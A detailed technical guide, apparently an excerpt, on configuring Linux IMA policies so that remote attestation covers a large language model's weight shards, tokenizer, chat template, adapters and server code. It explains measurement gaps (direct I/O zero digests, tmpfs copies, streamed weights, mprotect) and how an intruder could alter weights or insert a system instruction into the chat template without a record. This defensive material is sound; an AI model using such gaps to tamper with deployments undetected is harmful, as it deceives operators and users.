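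The zero digest stays the same even if the file changes. If an intruder replaces shard 17 between two direct opens, the second open produces the same record as the first. The kernel normally omits duplicates, so the measurement list doesn't change. A verifier should treat a zero digest for a model file as a failed check rather than skip the record as an unknown type.

Zohar explains in *ima api* that direct reads write into a program's memory pages, whereas IMA hashes from inside the kernel. A workaround using specially allocated memory succeeded for every hook except the one that recalculates a stored hash when a file closes, so IMA stopped hashing files opened for direct I/O. At first, these files left no record in the measurement list. The patch *always measure and audit files in policy* (Zohar, 2017) added the zero record so that the list contains every file that matches a `measure` rule.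 Zohar warned in the commit message that remote attestation servers "might complain about these unknown records".

### What permit_directio changes

In the 6.19.6 code, the policy option `permit_directio` clears the error that a direct open produces, but it doesn't make the kernel hash the file. That error blocks the open only under an `appraise` rule in enforce mode, where the option turns a "Permission denied" failure into a successful open even though the kernel could not check the contents. Under a `measure` rule alone, the open succeeds and the record contains zeros, with or without the option.

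An `appraise` rule without this option can therefore help, because it refuses a direct open of shard 17 unless the kernel has already checked the file through an ordinary open. The refused attempt can still leave a zero record, so a zero record doesn't prove that a program received the file. The operator also has to store a valid hash or signature for every file the rule covers.

### Getting a real digest for a direct load

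The simplest remedy is to open each shard normally before opening it for direct I/O. The kernel hashes the shard and sets the measured flag on the first open, and the direct open adds no record. Some loaders already do this because they read the file's header normally before loading the tensors directly. A script can do the same for all 30 shards, but it should keep its descriptors open until the server has opened the files so that the kernel can't evict the inodes.

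If the direct open comes first, the list contains a zero record, and a later ordinary open adds the real digest. The verifier needs a rule for such pairs. If it accepts the second record, it also accepts that the server may have read the file before the kernel hashed it.

This order of opens doesn't help on mounts where the kernel discards the measured flag every time, such as the usual FUSE mounts or, in Linux 6.13 to 7.0, overlays on XFS. On these mounts, the direct open produces a zero record even right after an ordinary open. The operator should keep the model on a local disk, outside the overlay.

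A loader can also get a real digest and keep its fast reads by opening the shard normally and then turning on `O_DIRECT` with `fcntl()`, because the kernel checks for the flag when the program opens the file. Hashing adds one complete read of the file, after which the loader reads the data from the disk again. IMA does not detect changes made below the filesystem between those two reads.

With `digest_type=verity` in the rule, the kernel uses the fs-verity digest instead of hashing the file, and `O_DIRECT` doesn't affect the measurement. But Linux handles direct reads of fs-verity files as ordinary cached reads, so the loader loses the speed benefit of direct I/O. The operator must also enable fs-verity on every shard. In the 6.18.9 source, a file without fs-verity causes an error and gets no measurement record, although a code comment describes a record with a zero digest.

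The same llama.cpp command can leave different records on different machines. *llama : Async DirectIO model loading on Linux* introduced direct reads, with a fallback for filesystems that don't support them. Release b7668, from early 2026, added the flag `--direct-io`, and llama.cpp's release notes describe a second fallback to ordinary reads if a direct read fails because of the memory address. The kernel hashes the file when the loader falls back to opening it normally, but it may record zeros instead of a hash on a disk that supports direct I/O. The release also disables direct I/O when the user explicitly enables `mmap`, so an operator can set that option to get consistent records.

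None of this changed in the first half of 2026. According to the Linux kernel log, the integrity update for 7.0 consisted of two bug fixes, neither related to mappings or direct I/O. The update for 7.1 (Linux kernel, 2026) lists no changes in these areas, and neither do the kernel's IMA commits from then until 4 August.

### Copies in tmpfs and shared memory

Some operators copy a model into memory, usually to `/dev/shm`, so that the server can restart quickly. `/dev/shm` is a tmpfs. The documented default policy has a `dont_measure` rule for tmpfs, and many custom policies start from a copy of that policy. With that rule in place, the server can load all 30 shards from `/dev/shm` without leaving a record.

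The measurement list can look correct even if the server loads an altered copy. When the copying tool reads shard 17 from disk and a rule covers that read, IMA records the approved digest with the on-disk path. The server then opens the copy, a different inode that any program with write access could have changed. A verifier who checks only digests might conclude that the server loaded the approved file.

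To close this gap, the policy needs a `measure` rule for the copies before the tmpfs exclusion, because the first matching rule decides whether the kernel measures a file. The kernel then hashes each copy when the server opens it. The default policy excludes ramfs, a simpler in-memory filesystem, from appraisal but not from measurement.

Weights leave no record of their own when they are held in an unnamed file or in a mapping with no file behind it. The system call `memfd_create()` returns a descriptor for an unnamed file in memory without an open, so `FILE_CHECK` doesn't run. IMA also deliberately skips measuring unnamed temporary files when a program creates them with the flag `O_TMPFILE`, according to a comment in Debian's source. If a mapping has no file behind it, `ima_file_mmap()` returns immediately. To have the weights measured, the loader should write them to a named file that the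 policy covers, close it, and open it again for reading.

If a loader creates a file, fills it and maps it through the same descriptor, the file is opened only once, while it is empty. A measurement taken at that open does not cover the weights, so it matters whether the loader closes the file and reopens it before mapping.

### Weights streamed from object storage

A streaming loader such as the Run:ai Model Streamer, which vLLM supports as a load format, can read weights from local files or fetch them from a cloud storage bucket straight into memory. The loader has to open each local shard, so `FILE_CHECK` applies. Weights from a bucket arrive through a network socket, which isn't a regular file, so IMA records nothing about them.

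The list still contains the server program and its libraries if the policy covers them. It may also contain the tokenizer and configuration, if the loader saves these small files to disk. A verifier who finds approved digests for ten small files and none for the 30 shards should treat the weights as unmeasured. The verifier should also treat new weights as unmeasured when a running server receives them over the network from a training process.

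The most direct remedy is to download the shards to a local disk and start the server from there. This uses disk space and delays the start, but the kernel then hashes the files the server opens. A bucket mounted through FUSE also gives the server files to open, but the kernel hashes each file in full every time the server opens it.

The loader could also hash the stream itself. The kernel function `ima_measure_critical_data()` can add a record for data in memory, but only kernel code can call it. An ordinary program would have to extend another TPM register and keep its own log. The verifier would then rely on the loader to report the bytes it loaded, and would first need to check the loader's own measurement.

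### Descriptors from another process

A process can open a file and pass the descriptor to another process through a Unix socket or by starting that process as a child. Some serving systems use this to let a privileged helper open the weights for a server with fewer rights. In Linux 6.19.6, IMA has no hook that runs when a process receives a descriptor, so it measures the weight file when the helper opens it and matches the policy against the helper's user and security label.

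A rule limited to the server's user ID misses the weights if a helper running as another user opens them and passes the descriptor to the server. A rule that selects files by their owner, label or filesystem applies regardless of who opens them. If the descriptor refers to unnamed memory, the helper should write the weights to a measured file first.

The table assumes a `measure` rule for `FILE_CHECK` that covers the model directory, and a file that IMA has not measured before.

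| Loading path | Hook that applies | What the list contains | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only memory mapping | `FILE_CHECK`, at the open | Digest of the whole file | None needed; an `MMAP_CHECK` rule doesn't help |
| Ordinary `read()` | `FILE_CHECK`, at the open | Digest of the whole file | None needed |
| `O_DIRECT`, including most GPUDirect Storage loaders | `FILE_CHECK`, at the open | Digest of zeros | Open the file normally first, or use fs-verity |
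| Copy in tmpfs or `/dev/shm` | `FILE_CHECK`, at the open | No record if the policy excludes tmpfs | Put a `measure` rule for the copies before the exclusion |
| `memfd_create()`, `O_TMPFILE` or anonymous memory | None | No record | Write a named file, close it and open it again |
| Stream from object storage | None | No record of the weights | Download the shards to a local disk first |
| Descriptor from another process | `FILE_CHECK`, when the other process opens the file | Digest, if the rule covers that process | Select files by owner, label or filesystem |

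## Which rules select weight files and tokenizers?

An IMA rule can select model files by the filesystem that stores them, by their owner or security label, or by the process that opens them, but not by name. In the running example, the operator can put `/srv/models` on its own volume and measure every file that a program reads from it. When the server first starts, IMA then adds about 40 records, one for each shard and small file.

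### The parts of a rule

The Linux kernel documentation gives the format of a rule as an action followed by conditions. The rule for the model volume looks like this:

```
measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ fsuuid=5d0c7f8e-3b1a-4c52-9e64-a7f2b8d41c09
```

Here `measure` is the action, `func` is the hook, `mask` is the kind of access and `fsuuid` is the volume. The rule applies only to files that meet every condition. A single rule can't match either of two volumes, so an operator with two model volumes writes two rules.

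Besides `measure`, `appraise` and `audit`, IMA has a `hash` action, which updates the hash in a file's metadata without adding an entry to the measurement list. Each action has a counterpart that exempts files, such as `dont_measure`, though `dont_audit` has existed only since Linux 6.19.

The IMA documentation's *Policy Syntax* describes two forms of `mask`. `MAY_READ` matches only when a program opens the file read-only, while `^MAY_READ` also matches when it opens the file for reading and writing. Without a `mask`, the rule applies even when a program opens a file only to write it, so a download could add a record for a shard that is still empty.

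Rule options change how IMA records a measurement. `template=` sets the record's format, `digest_type=verity` requires an fs-verity digest, and `pcr=` selects a different TPM register. An operator could use `pcr=` to keep model records apart from those for the rest of the system. The kernel accepts register numbers up to 63, but a typical TPM has only 24 registers. Registers 16 and 23 are unsuitable for evidence because ordinary software can reset them.

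### The first match decides

Zohar (2008), in *ima_policy.c*, handles the matching in one loop. In Linux 6.11.5, it works like this:

```
wanted = measure, dont_measure, appraise, dont_appraise, ...
for each rule, from the top:
    action not in wanted?        go to the next rule
    any condition fails?         go to the next rule
    note the action
    remove the action and its dont_ counterpart from wanted
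    wanted empty?                stop
```

The first matching `measure` or `dont_measure` rule therefore decides whether IMA measures the file, and later rules of either kind have no effect on it. Appraisal has its own first match. For example, suppose the server runs as user 990 and reads a copy of shard 17 from `/dev/shm` under these rules:

```
dont_measure fsmagic=0x01021994
measure func=FILE_CHECK uid=990
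appraise func=FILE_CHECK fowner=991
```

The number `0x01021994` identifies tmpfs, so the first rule matches, and the kernel skips the second and adds no record to the measurement list. It still checks the third rule, and IMA appraises the copy if user 991 owns it.

If two `measure` rules cover the same file, IMA creates one record in the format that the first rule sets. A rule without `func` matches at every hook, so a short exclusion like the first one above also exempts programs that run from tmpfs.

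### No condition for a path or a name

IMA rules cannot select files by path, so no rule can match `*.safetensors` or `/srv/models/m70b/`. The kernel's structure for a parsed rule has fields for the hook, filesystem, users, groups and labels, but none for a path. The IMA documentation explains that the file "can be anywhere or have links", and that only its hash identifies it.

File names would be an awkward basis for a rule because Hugging Face's download cache stores each shard under a name made from its hash, and the `.safetensors` name is only a symbolic link to that file. An intruder could also evade a name rule by renaming the file and editing the index.

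The operator therefore has to arrange the storage so that model files share some property the kernel can check. Including a few other files does little harm. For example, a `README.md` on the model volume adds one record if somebody reads it.

### Selecting by filesystem

The `fsuuid` condition matches one filesystem by its UUID, which `blkid` prints. According to *add policy support for file system uuid*, the patch that introduced the condition, a rule could previously select all ext4 partitions on a machine but not a particular one. For a model store, `fsuuid` is usually the best choice because it covers every file on the volume, regardless of who owns the file or which process opens it.

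The rule stops matching if the operator reformats the volume, since the new filesystem normally gets a new identifier. It also doesn't match if the server opens the files through an overlay, because the kernel checks the filesystem of the opened inode, which is then the overlay rather than the disk beneath it. Bind mounts don't have this problem.

`fsmagic` and `fsname` select files by filesystem type. `fsmagic` takes a number, such as `0xEF53` for ext4, and `fsname` takes a name, such as `xfs`. Zohar (2018) proposed `fsname` in *define a new policy condition based on the filesystem name*, partly because FUSE did not export its number. The kernel developer Christoph Hellwig (2018) objected to an earlier version: "Policies based on a file system type are complete and utterly bogus". The condition was accepted anyway, but his objection applies to a model store. If the model store and the system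 disk both use XFS, a rule with `fsname=xfs` measures the operating system's files along with the weights.

For FUSE, newer kernels are more precise. In the pull request *subsystem updates for v6.19*, Zohar (2025) lists a condition called `fs_subtype`, which tells one FUSE program from another. Horn (2025), who wrote it, combines it with `fsname` in *add dont_audit and fs_subtype to policy language*, using `fsname=fuse fs_subtype=sshfs` to pick out directories mounted over SSH. A bucket mount could have a rule of the same form:

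```
measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ fsname=fuse fs_subtype=s3fs
```

The FUSE program supplies the subtype, and Horn warns in the commit message that operators who filter on it have to restrict or audit FUSE mounts. An intruder who can mount a filesystem could choose a subtype that no `measure` rule covers, or one that a `dont_measure` rule exempts. Leaving out `fs_subtype` and measuring all FUSE files is safer but requires more hashing.

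The grammar has gained no other selector since then. The only later entry in the IMA documentation's change log, up to April 2026, adds a signature type for appraisal.

### Selecting by owner or by reader

`fowner` and `fgroup` match the user and group that own a file. If a deployment account with user ID 991 owns all model files, `fowner=991` matches them on any filesystem, including tmpfs. But when root copies an altered shard into place, the new file normally belongs to root, so the rule doesn't match it. If a mount remaps user IDs, as some container mounts do, the kernel checks the remapped owner rather than the one stored on disk.

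`uid`, `gid` and the SELinux condition `subj_type` match the process instead of the file. If the server runs as UID 990, a rule with `uid=990` makes IMA measure whatever the server reads, including an adapter in a temporary directory or a tokenizer in the server's home directory. The rule also covers every log and cache the server reads, and it misses files that a helper opens for the server under another account. If a container has its own user namespace, the rule needs the host's number for the account, which differs from the one visible inside the container.

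A rule that matches files misses weights stored in an unexpected place, and a rule that matches the reading process misses weights that some other process reads. An operator can use both rules, and a shard that matches both still produces a single record.

### Why the built-in tcb policy is not enough

The boot option `ima_policy=tcb` loads 13 exclusions followed by seven `measure` rules. Two of these rules cover ordinary reads, using `FILE_CHECK` and the `^MAY_READ` mask, and both apply only to root, whose user number is 0. One has the condition `uid=0`, which checks the process's real user. The other has `euid=0`, which checks its effective user, the identity that normally decides what the process may access. An inference server that runs under its own account, as is common practice, can therefore load all 30 shards without leaving a record. So can a server that is root only inside a container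 with its own user namespace, because the rules check its user number on the host. A container that runs as the host's root does trigger the rules, unless it loads the weights from `/dev/shm`, which the tmpfs exclusion covers.

A missing record at least alerts the verifier. The measurement list is more misleading if root runs a checksum tool over the model directory after a download, because the tool opens all 40 files as root and IMA records their approved digests. If an intruder then alters shard 17 and the server opens it as user 990, no rule matches that open, so the list still shows only the shard's approved digest.

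The older option `ima_tcb` is narrower still. It has only the `uid=0` rule, with the exact form of `mask`, and doesn't measure policy files.

### A working policy for the 140 GB model

In this policy, the server runs as user 990 and `/srv/models` is a separate XFS volume. The hexadecimal numbers in the second group identify proc, sysfs and the two versions of cgroup, which are kernel-generated filesystems with no stored files.

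```
# A: changes to the policy and to other security settings
measure func=POLICY_CHECK
measure func=CRITICAL_DATA
# B: pseudo filesystems
dont_measure func=FILE_CHECK fsmagic=0x9fa0
dont_measure func=FILE_CHECK fsmagic=0x62656572
dont_measure func=FILE_CHECK fsmagic=0x27e0eb
dont_measure func=FILE_CHECK fsmagic=0x63677270
# C: the model volume
measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ fsuuid=5d0c7f8e-3b1a-4c52-9e64-a7f2b8d41c09
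# D: copies of the model in memory
measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=MAY_READ fsmagic=0x01021994 uid=990
# E: everything else in memory
dont_measure func=FILE_CHECK fsmagic=0x01021994
# F: anything else the server reads
measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ uid=990
```

| Group | What it captures | What it misses | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Later policy loads; kernel state such as the hash of the SELinux policy | Events before these rules were active | One or two per policy load, and a few for kernel state |
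| B | Nothing; it keeps group F away from files such as `/proc/meminfo` | No model files, since these filesystems can't store any | None |
| C | Shards, tokenizer, configuration, template and adapters on the volume | Model files stored anywhere else, or opened through an overlay | 40 at the first start |
| D | Files that the server opens read-only in `/dev/shm` | Copies that another account opens | 40 if the server loads from memory, otherwise few |
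| E | Nothing; it keeps group F away from shared memory | Files in tmpfs that group D doesn't match | None |
| F | Adapters, tokenizers and other files outside the volume | Files that a helper opens for the server | Dozens for a small compiled server, thousands for one written in Python |

Group D uses `MAY_READ` without the `^` because worker processes exchange data through shared-memory files in `/dev/shm`, which they usually open for both reading and writing. With `^MAY_READ`, IMA would hash those files too, and some of them are large. A loader normally opens weights for reading only, so plain `MAY_READ` still matches the weights but skips files opened for both.

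C, D and F can go in any order, but D must come before E. The `POLICY_CHECK` rule is at the top for a similar reason. In the built-in `tcb` policy, the tmpfs exclusion comes first and has no `func`, so by the logic of the loop it also exempts a policy file that an operator loads from a tmpfs directory such as `/run`.

Group C can record files that the server never loaded. If the volume holds ten models of this size and a nightly backup reads them all, IMA hashes 1.4 TB and the list grows to 400 records, even if the server loaded only one model. Adding `uid=990` to the rule would prevent this, but then a root helper could open the weights without a record. Running the backup on another copy of the models avoids both problems.

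Group F is optional and is meant to reveal files that the operator didn't expect the server to read. Its usefulness depends on how many approved digests the verifier has for the server's code and libraries. Without F, the operator can also drop B and E, because IMA doesn't measure a file that no rule matches.

After loading the policy and starting the server, the operator can count the model's records:

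```
grep -c /srv/models/m70b/ /sys/kernel/security/integrity/ima/ascii_runtime_measurements
```

The number should equal the number of files the server opened. If it is lower, the loader may be using a path that leaves no record, or the UUID may be wrong.

### The small files and the adapters

A model computes on numbers, and the tokenizer maps pieces of text to those numbers. If an intruder swaps the entries for " not" and " now" in the tokenizer file, all 30 weight shards still have their approved digests, but a user who writes "do not delete the backup" sends the model the numbers for "do now delete the backup". The swap also affects the model's answers, since the server uses the same table to turn numbers back into text.

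The chat template is easier to abuse because it is readable text, and it can add a system instruction before the user's message. Adding one sentence to the template can make the model recommend a product in every conversation, and deleting one can remove a safety instruction that the auditor's tests relied on. Some servers also accept a template as text on the command line, so there is no template file for IMA to measure.

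The configuration file contains settings such as the number of layers, the numeric precision and how the model encodes each token's position. A wrong value often makes the model fail at once, but a changed position setting may only degrade answers to long inputs. A separate generation file may set the tokens at which the model stops and the default temperature, which controls how random the output is.

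An adapter changes the weights themselves without touching the shards. The common type, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one:

```
W' = W + B × A
```

If `W` has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. With a rank of 16, `B` and `A` together contain 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 numbers, or 0.4% as many. An adapter is therefore a small download, but it can change a model's behaviour substantially, and many servers can load one while running.

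An adapter usually consists of a weight file and a configuration file, and IMA records each one when the server first opens it. The operator should keep adapters on the model volume so that group C covers them. The approved list needs to include their digests and specify which adapters may be used with which model, because IMA records the files separately and doesn't link adapters to models.

### Using SELinux labels instead of a volume

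SELinux is a Linux security module that attaches a label to every file and process. An operator can define a type such as `model_file_t`, assign it to everything under `/srv/models`, and replace group C with this rule:

```
measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ obj_type=model_file_t
```

The rule yields the same 40 records, needs no separate volume, and can cover several disks. It also comes closest to selecting files by name, because SELinux's labelling tools accept path patterns. The operator could assign the type only to files ending in `.safetensors` and `.json`, but that would leave out a chat template ending in `.jinja`.

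Labels can change without any change to the data. Container tools such as Podman can relabel a directory when mounting it into a container, after which the rule no longer matches. Root can usually relabel a file too. The rule `measure func=CRITICAL_DATA` in group A helps somewhat by making IMA record a hash of the loaded SELinux policy, but that hash doesn't show each file's label. The `label=` condition for `CRITICAL_DATA` selects kinds of kernel data and is unrelated to file labels.

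In the 6.11.5 source, while a built-in policy is still active, the kernel rejects a rule that names a misspelled or undefined type. Once a custom policy is in force, the kernel accepts the rule with a warning, but the rule matches nothing, so the policy looks right and records no shards.

Two bugs had the opposite effect. During a reload of the SELinux policy, older kernels could treat a label rule as a match for files without that label. According to the commit that fixed this, the result was extra measurements. The 6.19 update that Zohar listed fixes a related fault with undefined labels. With a rule like `dont_measure obj_type=var_log_t`, a false match would be worse, because it could exempt a shard from measurement. On older kernels, the operator can avoid this by placing the `measure` rule for the models before any label exclusion.

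### What a broad read rule does

An operator who is unsure where the model files are could leave out the selectors:

```
measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ
```

This measures the weights, but also every log, database and cache that any program reads. Suppose 20 status files each change once a minute and a monitoring program reads them after every change. Each new version has a new digest, so IMA adds 20 × 1,440 = 28,800 records a day. Within four days, the total exceeds the 100,000 records that the IMA documentation describes as a normal upper range. The documentation estimates up to 300 bytes per record, so these files add up to about 8.6 MB a day, and each record also requires a slow TPM operation.

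These records are useless to the verifier because nobody can approve the digest of a log file in advance. The same is true of GPU code that some inference servers compile when they first start and then cache. A broad rule also makes the kernel hash large files unrelated to the model, such as disk images and training checkpoints, whenever somebody opens them.

Even under the built-in policy, which measures all executed files but only root's reads, "normal users can easily run the machine out of memory" by building and running programs, according to a comment in Zohar's source.

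A broad rule with exclusions for noisy files is hard to get right. The Gentoo Wiki's *Integrity Measurement Architecture/Recipes* shows how to exclude logs by SELinux type. Its example system has 15 types of log file, and each needs its own `dont_measure` rule. If the operator later installs a program with a new type of log file, IMA measures those logs too. A policy with rules only for the files to be measured doesn't need a complete list of exclusions.

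### Loading the policy

At boot, Linux normally loads a custom policy from `/etc/ima/ima-policy`. The IMA documentation warns that a malformed file, even an empty one, prevents the machine from booting. It recommends testing the rules on a running system first:

```
echo /root/ima-policy.test > /sys/kernel/security/ima/policy
dmesg | tail
```

A syntax error produces "Invalid argument", and the kernel log gives details. Rules that contain SELinux labels can pass a test and still fail at boot, because the SELinux policy may not be loaded yet.

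The first custom policy replaces the built-in measurement rules. An operator who boots with `tcb` and then loads the policy above has to add the built-in rules for executables and kernel modules again. Some rules that depend on the processor architecture or the kernel's build options stay in force and come before the custom rules.

If the kernel was built with `CONFIG_IMA_WRITE_POLICY`, later loads can append rules, but the kernel never deletes a rule before the next boot. The first matching rule decides, so an intruder who appends `dont_measure` for the model volume can't cancel the `measure` rule above it. For the same reason, the operator can't append a rule to correct an earlier one. If the tmpfs exclusion was loaded without group D, appending D has no effect, and the operator has to reboot with a corrected policy file.

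Until the operator loads a custom policy, an intruder with root access can remove all the `tcb` rules by loading a policy with a single harmless rule. Loading the operator's policy early in the boot prevents this.

### How a verifier learns which policy was in force

One approach is to accept only signed policies. The rule `appraise func=POLICY_CHECK appraise_type=imasig` makes the kernel reject any policy file without a valid signature from a key it trusts. The operator must then write the file's path to the policy interface, as in the test above, because the kernel can't check a signature on rules written directly to the interface. The built-in `secure_boot` policy contains this rule, and the build option `CONFIG_IMA_APPRAISE_REQUIRE_POLICY_SIGS` makes the rule permanent.

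A signature shows that somebody approved the policy, but an old signed policy that predates the model volume would also pass the check. To let the verifier identify which policy the machine loaded, `measure func=POLICY_CHECK` records the digest of each policy file that the kernel loads by path. The rule must be active before the load, so the copy in group A covers only later loads. Booting with `ima_policy=tcb` covers the first load, but also records everything root reads until the custom policy takes over.

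For rules that an operator writes directly as text, Enrico Bravi's two commits of 4 August 2026 in the Linux kernel log add these records:

- `ima_policy_written` contains the text exactly as the operator wrote it. The kernel records it before parsing, whether or not it then accepts the rules. It requires an active `measure func=POLICY_CHECK` rule.
- `ima_policy_loaded` contains the policy as text when it takes effect. It requires a `CRITICAL_DATA` rule, which the architecture's own policy supplies on kernels that don't insist on signed policies.

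The first record matters when an intruder's policy omits both rules, because the old policy still applies while the kernel reads the new text. The second shows what the kernel made of that text. Unlike a record for a shard, both include the data itself in hexadecimal, so the verifier can read the rules and check that the model volume's UUID appears in a `measure` rule above any exclusion that would match it. This command prints the latest loaded policy:

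```
awk '/ima_policy_loaded/ {data = $6} END {print data}' \
  /sys/kernel/security/integrity/ima/ascii_runtime_measurements | xxd -r -p
```

Zohar's (2026) June list of changes for Linux 7.2 contains neither commit, so both will probably first appear in Linux 7.3. An operator can check whether a kernel has them by loading a policy and looking for the new records. On older kernels, a verifier has to rely on signed policies and the digest of the policy file, and should reject machines that load their rules as unsigned text.

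## Which rules cover the inference server, its libraries and its Python code?

A compiled inference server needs a `BPRM_CHECK` rule for the program and an `MMAP_CHECK` rule for its shared libraries. A server written in Python also needs `FILE_CHECK` rules, because the interpreter reads Python code as ordinary data. None of these rules records the server's command-line arguments or environment variables, which can change how the server uses the approved weights.

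### A compiled server

llama.cpp's server, `llama-server`, is a compiled program. When user 990 starts it, IMA hashes the file before its first instruction runs. The dynamic loader, a small program that finds shared libraries, then maps each library as executable. With both rules active, the measurement list gains records for files like these (the list itself doesn't show the hook):

```
/opt/llama/bin/llama-server          BPRM_CHECK
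/usr/lib64/ld-linux-x86-64.so.2      MMAP_CHECK   the dynamic loader
/usr/lib64/libc.so.6                 MMAP_CHECK
/opt/llama/lib/libllama.so           MMAP_CHECK
/opt/llama/lib/libggml-cuda.so       MMAP_CHECK   code for NVIDIA GPUs
/usr/lib64/libcuda.so.<version>      MMAP_CHECK   NVIDIA's driver library
```

Group F of the policy covers whatever user 990 reads, including the libraries, which the loader opens for reading. It doesn't cover `llama-server`, because the kernel opens a program with the access mode `MAY_EXEC`, which `^MAY_READ` doesn't match.

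The hooks share one measured flag per file. If a checksum tool has already read `libggml-cuda.so` under a `FILE_CHECK` rule, IMA adds no second record when the server maps the library. The record identifies the library's contents but doesn't prove that the server ran them.

A third hook, `CREDS_CHECK`, matters for programs such as `sudo` that run with a different identity from the user who starts them. `BPRM_CHECK` compares a rule's user conditions with the old identity, and `CREDS_CHECK` is meant to use the new one. According to the commit log in Linux kernel (2026), `CREDS_CHECK` had stopped using the new identity, so the rule `measure func=CREDS_CHECK euid=0` missed `sudo` and recorded only the commands that `sudo` started. Linux 6.19 fixed this. An inference server seldom needs the hook, because a `BPRM_CHECK` rule without a user condition covers every program.

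### Write protection for running programs

While `llama-server` runs, the kernel blocks attempts to open its executable for writing with the error "Text file busy". Weight files don't have this protection, so if a program opens one for writing while the server is using it, IMA can only record a violation.

Shared libraries, like weight files, can be overwritten while the server is using them. The kernel blocks writes to the dynamic loader's file only until it has mapped the file, as the code in Brauner's *Revert "fs: don't block i_writecount during exec"* shows, and the loader opens the other libraries as ordinary files. If somebody overwrites `libllama.so` in place, the running server may execute the new bytes. The violation check in Debian's 6.19.6 source covers `MMAP_CHECK`, so IMA then adds a violation to the measurement list. Renaming a finished copy into place avoids the problem, as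 it does for shards.

A few kernel releases lacked the protection for programs. Brauner had removed it and later explained, in the thread on Salaün's *Add O_DENY_WRITE (complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK)* (2025), that it broke some uses and caused spurious failures, for example with the programming language Go. The developer of the mold linker, a tool that builds executables, traced mysterious crashes to the removal, after which mold had begun overwriting running programs. Torvalds restored the protection for Linux 6.13 in *Merge tag 'vfs-6.13.exec.deny_write_access.revert'*, and Brauner marked the fix for older stable kernels too.

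IMA depends on this protection because it does not check for open writers at `BPRM_CHECK`. In Salaün's thread, Roberto Sassu described the attack that would work without the protection. A program opens the executable for writing, waits for IMA to hash the genuine contents, and then changes them. The measurement list shows the approved digest and no violation.

The one remaining exception to the block on writing to a running program is for files whose contents a storage manager fetches on demand. Goldstein (2024) introduced it in *don't block write during exec on pre-content watched files*. An operator who uses such a storage manager should copy the server program to an ordinary local disk before starting it.

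### A Python server

vLLM and SGLang are Python packages, and the way they start affects the list. The command `vllm serve` runs a short launcher script whose first line names the Python interpreter. The kernel calls the `BPRM_CHECK` hook for the script and again for the interpreter, so IMA records both. With `python3 -m sglang.launch_server`, it records only the interpreter. In both cases, `MMAP_CHECK` adds the compiled extensions, including PyTorch's libraries.

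The rest of the server is thousands of Python files that the interpreter opens and reads. They schedule requests, apply the chat template and choose each output token. An intruder could edit one of them to add a sentence to every prompt, and every digest from `BPRM_CHECK` and `MMAP_CHECK` would stay the same. Group F records the altered file if the server runs as user 990.

Python usually doesn't read the source files at all. It compiles each module to bytecode, saves the result in a `.pyc` file, and on later starts loads that file if the source still has the same size and modification time. This has two consequences for the approved list:

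- It has to include the `.pyc` files. An intruder can change a `.pyc` file and leave the source intact, and the interpreter will run the altered bytecode.
- By default, each `.pyc` file contains the source's modification time. Two machines that installed the same package at different times therefore have different digests for the same code.

The operator can avoid the mismatch by building the Python environment once and copying the finished files to every machine, or by compiling the modules with `python3 -m compileall --invalidation-mode unchecked-hash`, which stores a hash of the source instead of its modification time. Either way, the server's account shouldn't have write access to the compiled files, or Python may replace them.

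### AT_EXECVE_CHECK and CPython

Linux 6.14 added a way for an interpreter to ask the kernel whether it may run a script. The interpreter opens the file and passes the descriptor to the system call `execveat()` with the flag `AT_EXECVE_CHECK`:

```
fd = open("scheduler.py", O_RDONLY)
execveat(fd, "", argv, envp, AT_EMPTY_PATH | AT_EXECVE_CHECK)
    ima_bprm_creds_for_exec()       BPRM_CHECK on scheduler.py
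returns 0 if the kernel would allow execution, otherwise an error
```

The call checks a file without running it. Two process settings, called securebits, define what the interpreter should then allow. If `SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE` is set, the interpreter should run only files that pass the check. If `SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE` is set, it should refuse code from the command line or a terminal. When neither bit is set, the Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* (2024) recommends that interpreters still make the call but ignore the result, so that administrators can see what ran. If Python made this call for every import, a `BPRM_CHECK` rule could record Python modules too.

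CPython, the standard Python interpreter, does not appear to use the flag. A developer proposed it on Python's discussion forum in *Adding support for Linux IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture)*. A respondent doubted that the project would accept such checks, because users would expect them to be complete and its staff could not promise that. The respondent suggested audit hooks instead, which let an operator build a custom interpreter that runs its own check before loading code. Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference list Python among the interpreters that still need changes, and the sample they cite is for spython, a separate project. To check a particular build, an operator can run the server under `strace -f -e trace=execveat`.

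Even with adoption, the kernel would reject most Python modules before IMA's hook ran, because they usually lack execute permission. A script can also change after the check but before the interpreter reads it. Salaün proposed a flag, `O_DENY_WRITE`, to block writes during that time, but Brauner rejected it, saying user space should handle the problem. Sassu suggested also running IMA's violation check at `BPRM_CHECK`, but the 6.19.6 source doesn't do this. For now, `FILE_CHECK` is the better hook for measuring Python code because it already has that check and doesn't require execute permission.

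### The mprotect gap

A program can run code from a file without triggering `MMAP_CHECK`. It maps the file as readable and then calls `mprotect()` to make the mapping executable. IMA can't hash the file at that second step, and in the 6.19.6 source the outcome depends on the policy:

| Policy | Result of the `mprotect()` call |
|---|---|
| No `appraise` rules at all | The call succeeds and leaves no trace |
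| `appraise` rules for other files, and a `measure func=MMAP_CHECK` rule for this one | The call succeeds, and the audit log gains a `failed-mprotect` message |
| An `appraise func=MMAP_CHECK` rule for this file | The call fails |

The `failed-mprotect` message in the second case doesn't mean that the kernel refused the change. An `appraise` rule closes the gap, but it requires a valid hash or signature on every library it covers. Group F is easier to maintain. IMA records the file when a program running as user 990 opens it, which the program must do before mapping it.

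Neither rule covers code that a program copies into memory with no file behind it and then makes executable. The `mprotect()` hook returns immediately for such memory. Many legitimate programs create executable memory this way when they compile code as they run, so an operator often can't forbid it.

### Code compiled while the server runs

vLLM and SGLang generate part of their GPU code after they start. They use Triton, a compiler that turns functions written in a form of Python into programs for the GPU, and save the results in a cache directory. During the first start, the server passes the new GPU code from memory to the driver, so IMA has no file to measure. On later starts, the server reads the code from the cache, and group F records digests that aren't on the approved list.

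Triton also builds small shared libraries that launch the GPU code. The server maps these as executable, so they fall under `MMAP_CHECK`. The C compiler that builds them falls under `BPRM_CHECK`.

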